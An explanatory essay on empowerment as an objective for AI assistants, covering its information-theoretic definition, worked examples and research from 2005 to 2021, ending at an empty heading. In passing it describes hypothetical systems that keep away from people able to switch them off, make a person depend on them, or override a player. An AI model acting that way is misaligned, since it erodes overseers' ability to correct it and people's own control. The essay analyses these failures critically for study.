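# Empowerment as an AI objective, and how it can inflate human influence

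## What empowerment measures and why it can mislead

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication, and is measured in bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to describe the control that an animal or a robot has over its surroundings. Some researchers have since proposed it as an objective for AI, under which an AI assistant should act to increase the empowerment of the person it serves. The assistant would then not have to work out what the person wants. But a person's measured influence can rise a great deal without her becoming any better able to get anything she might want. We can call this inflated influence.

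### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Suppose a woman sits in front of a panel with four buttons. One opens the window, one turns on the radio, one dims the lights and one calls a nurse. She can press one button, and the buttons never fail. To put a number on how much her choice settles, one starts with entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. For an outcome S that takes each value s with probability p(s), the entropy is

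H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which one occurred. If she presses the radio button 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. For an action A and an outcome S,

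I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know the action. With reliable buttons nothing remains, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome: 2 bits if she presses all four buttons equally often, 1.36 if she leans towards the radio, and none at all if she calls the nurse every time. The panel is the same throughout. Only her habits differ.

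Channel capacity takes her habits out of the calculation. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S),

where p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. The panel has a capacity of 2 bits whoever sits at it. The term comes from telecommunications. As MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, explains, capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can get messages across a noisy channel with an error rate as close to zero as she likes, a result that Claude Shannon proved in 1948.

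Noise lowers capacity by more than one might guess. A two-way switch that does the opposite of what a person asked one time in ten is the same channel as MacKay's example of a disk drive that gets one bit in ten wrong. If she uses both positions equally often, the outcome has 1 bit of entropy, but about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain even after you know which way she moved the switch. The capacity is the difference, about 0.53 bits, so a fault in one use out of ten removes nearly half of the switch's capacity. At a failure rate of one half the capacity is zero, because her choice no longer affects the odds of either outcome. A switch that does the opposite every time has a capacity of a full bit, because capacity depends only on how well outcomes track actions, and anyone who knows the fault can correct for it.

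### The measure itself

Empowerment is channel capacity with an agent's actions as the input and a later state of the world as the output. In a situation s,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is an action or a sequence of actions and S′ is the state afterwards. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

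Empowerment counts only causal influence. You can infer something about the weather from whether a man is carrying an umbrella, but he has no power over the weather. The calculation therefore uses the outcomes that follow when an action is set by intervention, rather than observed correlations between actions and outcomes. As Klyubin and his co-authors originally defined it, the measure also includes only effects the agent can perceive, so a button that changes something she can never detect adds nothing to her score.

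It is easy to misread the maximisation as a prediction. The way of choosing actions that attains the maximum usually involves a good deal of randomness. For the panel, it is pressing all four buttons equally often, and nobody expects her to behave like that. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximiser "a device for scoring the state" and distinguish it from any model of what the person will do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, call it a "probing" distribution and never use it to generate behaviour. A high score means that she could steer events in many directions, whether or not she ever will. (Effective empowerment, a variant from 2024, drops the maximisation and takes the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour.)

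Assuming that an agent picks every action equally often can understate its influence. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with a hundred possible actions, of which ninety-nine lead to the same state and one leads to another. Under equal choice, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is 1 bit, which is the sensible answer because the agent can reach two states. Longer plans make the distortion worse. In a toy world with three states and two actions, Jung and colleagues look five steps ahead from a state where the agent still has a choice. Most of the 32 possible plans end in a trap. Equal choice among the plans gives the agent the equivalent of 1.14 distinguishable outcomes, while the maximum stays at 2.

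Informally, empowerment is the logarithm of the effective number of successor states. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes a person can bring about. Two buttons that do the same thing count once because they lead to the same outcome. Four outcomes give 2 bits, and each doubling adds one more.

For noisy worlds, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm starts with every action equally likely and calculates how far each action's outcomes differ from the average over all actions. It then shifts probability towards the actions whose outcomes differ most, and repeats both steps until the estimate of the capacity stops changing.

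### Why give this objective to an assistant

Most methods for building assistants have the machine infer a person's goal from what she does and then help her towards it. Du and colleagues argue that this inference can go wrong in two ways. People may not choose as the machine's model of them assumes, or their actual goal may be missing from the list of candidates. In their example, a robot operates several doors and a person wants to reach door C. A robot that infers goals incorrectly identifies B as her target, while a robot that raises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not raise her empowerment further, since A is too small for her to pass through and D leads to the same place as C. This robot needs information about what she can do and where the doors lead, but not a model of what she wants.

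The objective also seems to leave the person being helped in charge. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry her to the far end or clear a path so she can walk. Clearing the path gives her more empowerment because she can then go where she likes, including back again, rather than only to the far end. Du and colleagues present the objective as a way to help people without limiting their autonomy.

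Keeping people in charge is an older concern in AI safety, and it has its own terms. A principal is a person or group that an AI should answer to. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models uses the word for the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its principal correct, redirect or stop it, and to help them do so.

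Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask at least four things of a corrigible system. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the problem. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Systems don't meet these requirements by default. One that maximises a fixed quantity has an incentive to resist being switched off or given a different aim, because it will usually get more of that quantity if neither happens.

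Other researchers emphasize different aspects of corrigibility. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, link corrigibility directly to empowerment by proposing AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated principals to guide, correct and control them.

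A working stop button is a channel from the principal's decision to the AI's later behaviour, and disconnecting the button destroys that channel. An AI that maximises its principal's empowerment therefore has an incentive to leave the button alone. The strength of that incentive depends on how much empowerment the AI could give the principal in other ways, because a single decision whether to press the button adds at most one bit.

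### The operation and the lamp

Suppose a hospital patient's assistant has time to arrange only one of two things. It can let her decide whether tomorrow's operation goes ahead, or it can install a sensor that sets her bedside lamp to one of eight colours depending on which of eight ways she taps the table. Both would work perfectly. Control over the operation gives her two distinguishable outcomes, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, while control over the lamp gives her eight, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An assistant that maximises her empowerment would therefore set up the lamp, and the hospital would decide about the operation without her.

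The arithmetic is correct, because she really can steer the room into more distinguishable states with the lamp than with her consent. But the formula doesn't weight decisions by importance, so a decision about surgery counts exactly as much as a decision between two cups. The lamp doesn't need to be reliable either. If it showed a wrong colour a third of the time, at random among the other seven, it would still carry about 1.15 bits and the assistant would still choose it.

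If time and attention were unlimited, an assistant would arrange both, for sixteen combined outcomes and 4 bits. But they are limited, and trivial channels tend to require less of them. Wiring up another lamp is much easier than changing how a hospital schedules surgery.

A better reply is to describe the world more coarsely. If the state S′ leaves out the colour of the lamp, tapping the table no longer counts as a change, and the operation scores higher. This works, but somebody has to decide which differences between states matter to the patient, and researchers turned to empowerment to avoid making that kind of judgement about a person's wishes.

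Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a general reason to expect cases like the lamp. Human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments in which people pursue them. For example, we care whether a room is clean, but hardly ever where each particle of dust lies. A person who holds one of N possible goals needs at most log₂ N bits of influence to act on it, or 2 bits for four goals. But the upper limit on empowerment grows with each additional step over which she can act, so an assistant that keeps raising the score will eventually add influence she has no use for.

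### How influence inflates

In the lamp example, the outcome depends on trivial or random choices, and the assistant does harm through what it neglects. It can also do harm directly. Suppose the patient's medicine arrives at eight every morning whatever she does. She has no influence over the delivery, and she would want it that way. An assistant could raise her measured influence by making the dose depend on which cup she happens to pick up, but then she could no longer count on her medicine.

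Magnified whims differ slightly because the person's action does express something, though only faintly, and the assistant gives it disproportionate consequences. The assistant might redecorate her flat because she called the curtains dull, or end a collaboration because she grumbled about a colleague. Every passing mood now leads to a visibly different future, so she can bring about more outcomes, but the calculation leaves out whether she would stand by any of them the next day. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term "goal-blind influence" for the information that a person's actions carry into the course of events and that her goal does not explain, for instance because she is exploring or acting partly at random.

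A person's control can also come to depend on the assistant, and this form of inflation is the hardest to detect from the score alone. The results of her actions depend on how the assistant responds, so the calculation treats the assistant's behaviour as a fixed part of her surroundings. Suppose the assistant removes the wall switches and lets her set the lights by voice to sixteen barely different levels, where before she had only on and off. Her influence over the lights rises from 1 bit to 4, but she keeps those four bits only as long as the assistant obeys, and she can no longer turn on a light without it. In the model that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, the robot's behaviour can even determine which of the human's actions work at all. This is a problem for corrigibility, because a principal who can act only through the AI has few ways left to correct it.

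Researchers have since revised the measure. Some versions replace the hypothetical behaviour in the definition with the person's actual behaviour, and others take her possible goals into account again. Each revision needs to be judged on whether it removes inflated influence and whether it introduces new faults.

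## 2005 to 2017: from an agent's own control to a rule for robots

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had animals in mind when they proposed empowerment. An animal can't learn by trying everything, since one mistake may kill it, and they doubted that deaths alone give evolution enough feedback to prepare a species for every situation. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), they suggested that creatures might use a stand-in for survival that they could improve from moment to moment without knowing what it would be good for. A bacterium might seek sugar, a chimpanzee rank and a person money, and having more of any of these gives them more options. Players of the board game Othello had already found that having more moves available is better, other things being equal.

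Counting the available moves is too crude, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results. So they used channel capacity. The channel's input is a sequence of n actions, which the agent picks at the start and carries out whatever happens on the way, and the output is what its sensors register after the last action. The same formula applies to a bacterium and a banker, and an agent needs only a model of its immediate surroundings to compute it.

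One of their examples already showed inflated influence. If sensors take resources to maintain, an animal that lives in total darkness and evolves towards higher empowerment will lose its eyes. But if the animal can produce a flash that its eyes can see, it will keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing helps it. This effect is a fault in an assistant that serves a person, though only a curiosity in a theory of how senses evolve.

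They also saw that someone has to decide when two results count as different. Whether you turn a page with your left hand or your right, the book ends up open at the same place, but you feel a different hand move. They therefore counted only what the agent itself perceives. That rule is reasonable for a robot with a known set of sensors, but a person perceives a great deal that she doesn't care about, so for her it leaves largely unsettled which results should count as different.

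### What sets the score

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, puts an agent in a maze of ten cells by ten, and Salge and colleagues reproduce the result. At each step the agent can move north, south, east or west or stay where it is, though walls block some moves. Five steps allow 3,125 different sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. Since nothing in the maze is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach in five steps. It ranges from 3.46 bits (11 cells) in the most confined position to 5.52 bits (46 cells) in the best. In an open field the agent could reach 61 cells.

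The result supports empowerment as a way of preparing for an unknown goal. Cells with high empowerment also tend to have a short average distance to every other cell in the maze, even though the calculation covers only five steps. An agent waiting in such a cell is well placed to reach a destination later picked at random. Jung and colleagues make the same argument, comparing the agent to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty. The argument assumes that every destination is equally likely. If the agent will need to reach one particular dead end, waiting at a junction may be a mistake, and Salge and colleagues accept that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal where its empowerment is low.

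Empowerment scores also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Over one step the agent has at most five outcomes, or 2.32 bits, and it gets the same score in a small room as in an open field if no wall is right next to it. Over a hundred steps it can reach all hundred cells from anywhere, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" because all situations look alike to an agent that can do everything. The computation required tends to keep horizons short in any case. With five possible moves at each step, ten steps already allow almost ten million sequences.

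The score depends just as much on how finely the model describes states. In another of the 2005 experiments, the agent shares a grid with a box. It can push the box in both versions of the experiment but can sense it in only one. When it can't sense the box, every cell has the same score, as though the box did not exist. When it can, the score rises near the box, because two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places.

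The same effect can come from a detail that nobody cares about, like the colour of the patient's lamp, and how much it adds depends on what else she controls. Suppose a woman gets the same lunch however she spends her morning. She has one possible outcome, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Now suppose the kitchen folds her napkin into one of eight shapes depending on what she did that morning, and the model includes the shape. She has eight possible outcomes, which give log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In general, if she can bring about N outcomes and one of them splits into eight that she can choose between, she has N + 7 outcomes, or log₂(N + 7) bits.

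| Outcomes at first | Empowerment at first | After one outcome splits into eight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits | 2.17 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits | 1.46 bits |
| 46 | 5.52 bits | log₂ 53 ≈ 5.73 bits | 0.20 bits |

If the napkin comes with every outcome, she has 8N outcomes and gains exactly 3 bits, whatever N is. A napkin that the kitchen folds at random adds nothing, because her actions don't affect it. The table also shows that a trivial detail raises the score most for people who control very little else, such as a patient confined to bed.

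A modeller can also create apparent influence by accident. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, in a model that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. Near 1.0, the model records the agent's position as 1 whichever way it steps. Near 1.5, a step can leave it at 1 or 2, so the agent seems to have an extra bit of control there, even though the line is the same everywhere.

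### Tipping points

In a continuous world, where a push can have any strength, one can either round the values or keep them exact and add noise. Without rounding or noise, even the tiniest difference between two pushes would show up in the result, and capacity would be infinite. Jung and colleagues found suitable amounts of noise by trial and error. With too little, almost every state scores close to the maximum, and with too much, the agent seems to control nothing in any state.

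Exact formulas are rare. As *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) notes, they exist only for a few special cases, such as a channel whose output is a fixed multiple of the input plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) gives an efficient method for systems that behave in this linear way. With one input and one output the capacity is

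C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N),

where P limits the average squared strength of the action, N is the variance of the noise, and g is the factor by which the world magnifies the action. If P is fifteen times N and the world magnifies nothing (g = 1), capacity is 2 bits. If it magnifies actions tenfold, capacity is about 5.3 bits. So empowerment tends to be high wherever small actions lead to very different futures.

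A pole balanced on its end has high empowerment because gravity magnifies the effect of every push. A slight tilt, left alone, grows more than tenfold within a second. When the pole hangs down, gravity pulls it back, so different pushes lead to similar results. Jung and colleagues simulated a one-metre pole with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. Every fifth of a second, their program tried five possible torques and applied the one leading to the state with the highest three-step empowerment. It swung the pole back and forth until it stood upright and then kept it there, much as a controller computed specifically for that task would have.

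The program also kept a simulated bicycle from falling over and swung a two-part robot gymnast up into a handstand. The gymnast is weaker evidence that a task can emerge from empowerment alone. Full torque in either direction could not hold the handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a third, ready-made action that computes the right torque for balancing and is useful only very close to the handstand.

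They acknowledge that someone might want the pole held at a slant, which maximizing empowerment would never achieve. They answer that a slant is an unnatural thing to ask for if nobody has specified a task. This seems fair for a pole, but people want particular things all the time, for reasons that have nothing to do with the physics of their surroundings.

The preference for the upright position also depends on the motor's strength. Salge and colleagues report that with a strong enough motor, the pole can score well hanging down, and the program leaves it there. A push can affect a system in several independent directions, and when the motor is weak, the score is highest if the power is concentrated in the direction it affects most. Suppose one position has two directions with power gains (the g² of the formula) of 9 and 0.1, and another has two with gains of 3. With noise of variance 1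 and a power limit of 1, the lopsided position scores 1.66 bits and the even one 1.32. With a limit of 100, the order reverses, and the scores are about 5.7 and 7.2. An assistant that gives a person stronger tools may therefore also change which situations it rates as good for her.

A tipping point, where small actions have large effects, is often a bad place for a person to be. An assistant could increase a person's empowerment by fitting a shower tap that goes from cold to scalding within a few millimetres. Most people would like much of their lives to resemble the hanging pole, where a slip makes no difference. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent that moves towards a cliff edge to have the option of jumping, though it would not jump. If its movements are noisy, the risk of falling by accident keeps it a little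 further back.

Whether noise protects a person in this way depends on where it enters. In the formula above, it enters after the world has magnified the action, so more magnification always increases capacity. If it enters before, the world magnifies the noise too, and capacity stays at 2 bits however large g becomes. For example, a woman's hand may shake as she reaches for a tap. If the assistant's model treats her decision as the action, the tremor is noise that enters before magnification, and beyond some point a more sensitive tap adds almost nothing to her empowerment. If the model treats her hand's movement as the action, the tremor is part of that action, so her mistakes count toward her empowerment and the most sensitive tap scores best.

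### Companions and the Three Laws

Up to this point, the agent had maximised its own empowerment. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game that also took the human player's empowerment into account. Their method, coupled empowerment maximisation, maximises a weighted sum of three quantities: the companion's own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and the companion's influence on what the player perceives.

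Salge and Polani report that the companion avoided standing right beside the player, where it would be in the way, and killed enemies that were about to shoot. When enemies threatened both of them, it escaped first, then rescued the player, who had more health to lose, and then dealt with its own attacker. When it maximised only its own empowerment, it did not follow the player into a narrow corridor, because a corridor leaves few places to go. It went through once its objective also included its influence on the player's perceptions.

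In one failure, the companion kept out of the player's line of fire because its model assigned equal probability to all the player's actions, including shooting it. Guckelsberger and his colleagues mitigated this with a "trust" assumption, under which the player never takes an action that would leave the companion with no empowerment. The companion was then less likely to flee. But the assumption is a guess about what the player will do, and empowerment was attractive partly because it avoided guesses about people.

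The following year Salge and Polani proposed the same kind of combination as a general guideline for robots. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had given his robots three laws: don't harm a human or let one come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. Robots can't apply these directly, because they would have to understand words like "harm", whose meaning lawyers dispute. So Salge and Polani replaced each law with a channel capacity.

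For self-protection they use robot empowerment, the channel capacity from the robot's actions to its own sensors. A broken robot has none, so the robot avoids damage without a separate penalty for it. In one of their simulations, a safety device switches the robot off whenever it is too close to a human. The robot's empowerment is zero inside that distance and low just outside it, since the human might take a step closer. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would therefore keep away from anyone able to stop it, which is the opposite of corrigibility.

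The robot protects the person by choosing actions that raise human empowerment, the channel capacity from her actions to her own sensors. In one example, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The robot scores best by standing in the beam so that she can pass, but it has this incentive only when she is close enough to the beam to use the gap. It also keeps a little distance from her so that it doesn't obstruct her.

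Salge and Polani replace obedience with human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it. With the same safety device, the score is highest in a ring around the person, at the distance where the person would switch the robot off by stepping towards it but not by stepping away. The robot's own empowerment drops in that ring. Salge and Polani observe that control over something two agents share is limited, so one agent gains control at the other's expense. They therefore prefer transfer from human to robot over the direction used in the game.

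A person's actions can affect what the robot senses in two ways. She can change the world directly and the robot can notice, or the robot can respond to her and then perceive the results of its own response. The robot can change its own responses far more easily than the rest of the world, so telling it to raise transfer empowerment largely means telling it to respond to her more. In the paper's simulation, a robot that copies the person's movements whenever it can see her gets a high score.

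A person's influence over a robot, measured in bits, does not depend on which response follows which action, provided the responses are consistent. Suppose she has eight gestures and the robot has eight places to stand. If each gesture sends it to a different place, she has 3 bits of influence over it. There are 40,320 ways to pair the gestures with the places, and all of them score 3 bits, including those in which beckoning sends the robot away. Once the robot responds to all eight gestures, a working off switch adds a ninth outcome and raises her influence by only log₂ 9 − log₂ 8, or 0.17 bits.

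Salge and Polani count this responsiveness as a benefit. A person could learn how the robot reacts and use her movements as a simple command language, so that her actions affect more of the world. She gains from this if she keeps her other means of acting. But the score gives the robot no reason to preserve those means, so it could replace them with itself, as the assistant did when it swapped the wall switches for voice control.

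The paper describes the three quantities as heuristics, secondary to the robot's main job, and does not claim that they amount to a complete ethics. It also acknowledges that the robot must recognise people and know what they can do and perceive. The sensors the robot attributes to a person determine which of her abilities it protects. If person and robot could both perceive everything, human empowerment and transfer empowerment would be equal. How far ahead the robot looks also matters, because some restrictions are good for people in the long run. Environmental laws, for example, limit what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot looking a few steps ahead would count only the loss.

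Salge and Polani also have no principled way to weigh the three scores. Under a strict ranking like Asimov's, only human empowerment would matter in practice, because there is nearly always some small way to increase it. A robot would also have to let every other robot on earth be destroyed to spare one person a scratch. They conjecture that human empowerment over a long enough horizon would make the other two scores unnecessary, because a robot that foresees being useful will keep itself working and stay responsive. They did not test this, and the maze result is a problem for it, because a very long horizon made every position in the maze look the same.

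### Letting actions respond to events

The last caveat is that the definition used in most calculations since 2005 fixed the whole sequence of actions in advance (open-loop, in engineering terms), but real people adjust their actions to what they observe. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected that allowing for this feedback would make little difference in most cases, though they mentioned an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which it raised empowerment. By 2017 Salge and Polani thought feedback was important, because their copying robot had shown how much influence can depend on one agent reacting to another.

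Closed-loop versions let each action depend on what has happened so far. Ordinary mutual information is then the wrong quantity, because a person's actions and her surroundings match partly because she affects them and partly because they affect her. Capdepuy's solution, which *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets beside the original formula, was to use directed information, which counts influence in one direction only:

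I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

Each term is the number of bits of information that her actions so far provide about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already provided. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains that the sum of these terms equals mutual information when influence runs only from actions to states.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani returned to feedback in 2025 with process empowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a similar closed-loop measure. It is the maximum directed information over all the ways a person could respond to events, and it covers the whole course of events as well as the final state.

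Suppose a light comes on at random above one of four buttons, and only that button opens a door. If a woman must choose her button beforehand and the model records only the door, her empowerment is zero, because the door opens one time in four whichever button she picks. If the model also records the light, her empowerment is 0.81 bits. If she can see the light before she presses, her empowerment is one full bit, because she can choose whether the door opens, and the older definition misses this control.

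The closed-loop measure is never lower than the open-loop one, so it can't correct the open-loop measure's inflation of influence. It can add to that inflation because it covers the whole course of events, so two routes to the same place count as two outcomes. In an open field, the agent's empowerment over five steps rises from log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, to log₂ 3,125, or 11.61 bits, although it can reach the same 61 cells in both cases.

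## 2020 to 2022: the first assistants and the first objections

In 2020 Du and colleagues put human empowerment to work in an assistant that learned alongside real people, which as far as they knew nobody had managed before. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn more reward. The reward in each state had two parts:

R = R_original + c × E_human.

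R_original covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is a weight the designers choose.

### What random rollouts reward

Computing channel capacity takes too long when a person is waiting for the assistant to respond, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. From the current state, the program simulates ten runs of random actions (rollouts) and takes the variance of their end points. High variance counts as high empowerment. For a swinging pendulum, the proxy peaks at the upright position, as empowerment does.

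Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, while capacity depends only on whether they can be told apart. Suppose a woman can get to either of two spots ten metres apart. She has 1 bit of empowerment, and the variance of her position is 25 square metres. If she can get to any of eleven spots spaced a metre apart over the same ten metres, she has 3.46 bits, but the variance falls to 10 square metres. An assistant that maximises variance would therefore give her the two extremes rather than all eleven spots.

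The stand-in also doesn't subtract noise, so a gust of wind that spreads out a craft's end points can raise it as much as a pilot's steering can. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they assume noise is small and roughly the same everywhere.

Random actions also rarely lead to outcomes that require skill or knowledge. If a door opens only to a four-digit code, ten random attempts will almost certainly leave it shut, so the door adds nothing to the score of a woman who knows the code. Random rollouts therefore favour situations in which a person acting at random still ends up in many different places. Capacity has the opposite fault, because it counts the door as an option for anyone who has a keypad, even if they don't know the code, since some sequence of presses would open it.

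### Blocks on a grid

In the first test, a simulation, heavy blocks trap a person on a grid, and an assistant can push the blocks to neighbouring cells. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the cell she wants to reach. Du and colleagues compared it with an assistant that infers her goal from her moves, treating either two cells or every cell on the grid as possible goals. Here they could estimate empowerment more directly, by sampling 1,000 runs and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached her goal, and the average number of steps when she did.

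| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every cell | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
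| Maximises the spread of random rollouts | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Goal inference fails when the assistant pushes a block onto the cell the person wants to reach. She then waits beside the block, the assistant learns nothing new from this, and both stay there until time runs out. Maximising empowerment avoids this failure but makes her journey longer. When the short list of possible goals is correct, inference is better.

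This test favours empowerment, because a trapped person needs an exit whatever her goal is. The grid also has nothing like the hospital patient's lamp that the assistant could use to raise the score without freeing her.

### The lander

The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Beginners usually crash. A software copilot overrides the player's command only when it estimates that another action would be better by more than a set margin. The copilot isn't given the location of the flags, but it does have the player's last 20 commands.

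Du and colleagues first tried four simulated pilots, each with a different defect. One pressed the wrong control 30% of the time and landed in 11.6% of games when flying alone. An ordinary copilot reduced that rate to 8.5%, while a copilot with the empowerment term raised it to 30.7%. The term also helped a pilot that did nothing and one that never used the main engine. It did not help a pilot that kept repeating its last action, which landed in 37.3% of games with the term and 38.4% with the ordinary copilot.

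Then 20 people, aged 21 to 49, played 25 practice games and 50 games with each copilot. They didn't know how the copilots differed, and the order varied between players. They landed 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot's actions made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their control over the craft higher too (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. In their comments, players described a steadier craft that responded less to the side thrusters, so the copilot helped them partly by taking away some of their control.

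Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the flags. The study therefore shows that the extra term improves a copilot trained on the player's task, but not how well a copilot would do without any information about the task.

A copilot that maximized only the player's empowerment would probably do badly at landing. A craft in the air can go left, right, up or down, but once it lands, the game ends and it can't move. Every rollout from the ground therefore ends in the same place, which reduces the player's empowerment score to zero. When Du and colleagues set c, the weight on empowerment, too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

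A simple model shows what the balance depends on. Suppose landing earns a reward L once and ends the game, while hovering earns c × E at every step. The assistant discounts the future, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ a little below 1. Hovering indefinitely is then worth cE/(1 − γ), and the assistant prefers it to landing at once if

c > L(1 − γ)/E.

With L = 100, E = 10 and γ = 0.99, the assistant hovers if the weight c is above 0.1. With γ = 0.999, it hovers if c is above 0.01, so a more patient assistant hovers at smaller weights.

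Du and colleagues set the balance by testing weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and keeping 0.001, which produced the most landings. This is sensible engineering, but it relies on knowing that the player wants to land, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge. They suggest combining empowerment with goal inference in future work.

The objection applies to any goal that rules out other options, such as signing a lease, having a child or spending one's savings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), a successor to this work, measures the influence people actually exert, but still lists this conflict as perhaps its main risk.

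### Counting states without looking at actions

To compute someone's empowerment, an assistant has to know which actions she could take and simulate what each would do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, their helper assists another program, the leader, and they propose three measures of the leader's choice. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state n steps ahead, H(S′), given how it actually behaves. Immediate choice looks one step ahead and assumes that different actions always lead to different states, so it equals the entropy of the leader's next action.

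Entropic choice is mutual information without the term that subtracts noise, H(S′ | A). In a deterministic world that term is zero, and entropic choice equals the leader's effective empowerment. In a noisy world, entropic choice also counts random variation. If the kitchen folds a woman's napkin at random into one of eight shapes, her empowerment stays the same but her entropic choice rises by 3 bits. Ignoring actions therefore creates a new way to inflate the score, through variation the person has no influence over. Franzmeyer and colleagues recognized that a helper could raise the score by behaving erratically, so they exclude variety that comes from the helper's own actions. However, variety that comes from anyone else, or from the weather, still counts.

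Another oddity of immediate choice is that it is highest when the leader has no reason to prefer any action. It measures the entropy of the leader's next action, and the leader is assumed to pick better actions more often. The woman with four buttons presses the radio button 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, so her immediate choice is 1.36 bits. If her assistant broke the radio and she then pressed all four buttons equally often, her immediate choice would rise to 2 bits.

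In their tests, though, choice and success mostly rose together. In a foraging game, two players must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of the maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with one that acted at random. A helper trained only to raise that number helped the leader collect nearly as many apples as one trained to maximize the apples collected. In a game of tag, three helpers trained to increase the leader's choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because their measure gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward arrives mainly when someone catches it. But in both games they calculated the leader's choice directly from its program, so the helpers had not yet learned from observation alone.

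They also found a version of the landing problem. An apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor, where the leader has few places to go. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but cared a great deal about later rewards blocked the entrance. When it looked further ahead, it moved aside, because the leader can walk back out of the corridor and so loses few options in the long run by going in. Looking further ahead wouldn't help with a landing that ends the game.

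In a second layout, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran the earlier method of Du and colleagues on both layouts, with the helper looking one, three or twelve steps ahead, and no setting passed both tests. At one step, the helper left the corridor clear but didn't open the door. At three, it opened the door but blocked the corridor. At twelve, it blocked the corridor and left the door shut. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's score mixed the helper's empowerment with the leader's.

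### Shuffled keys

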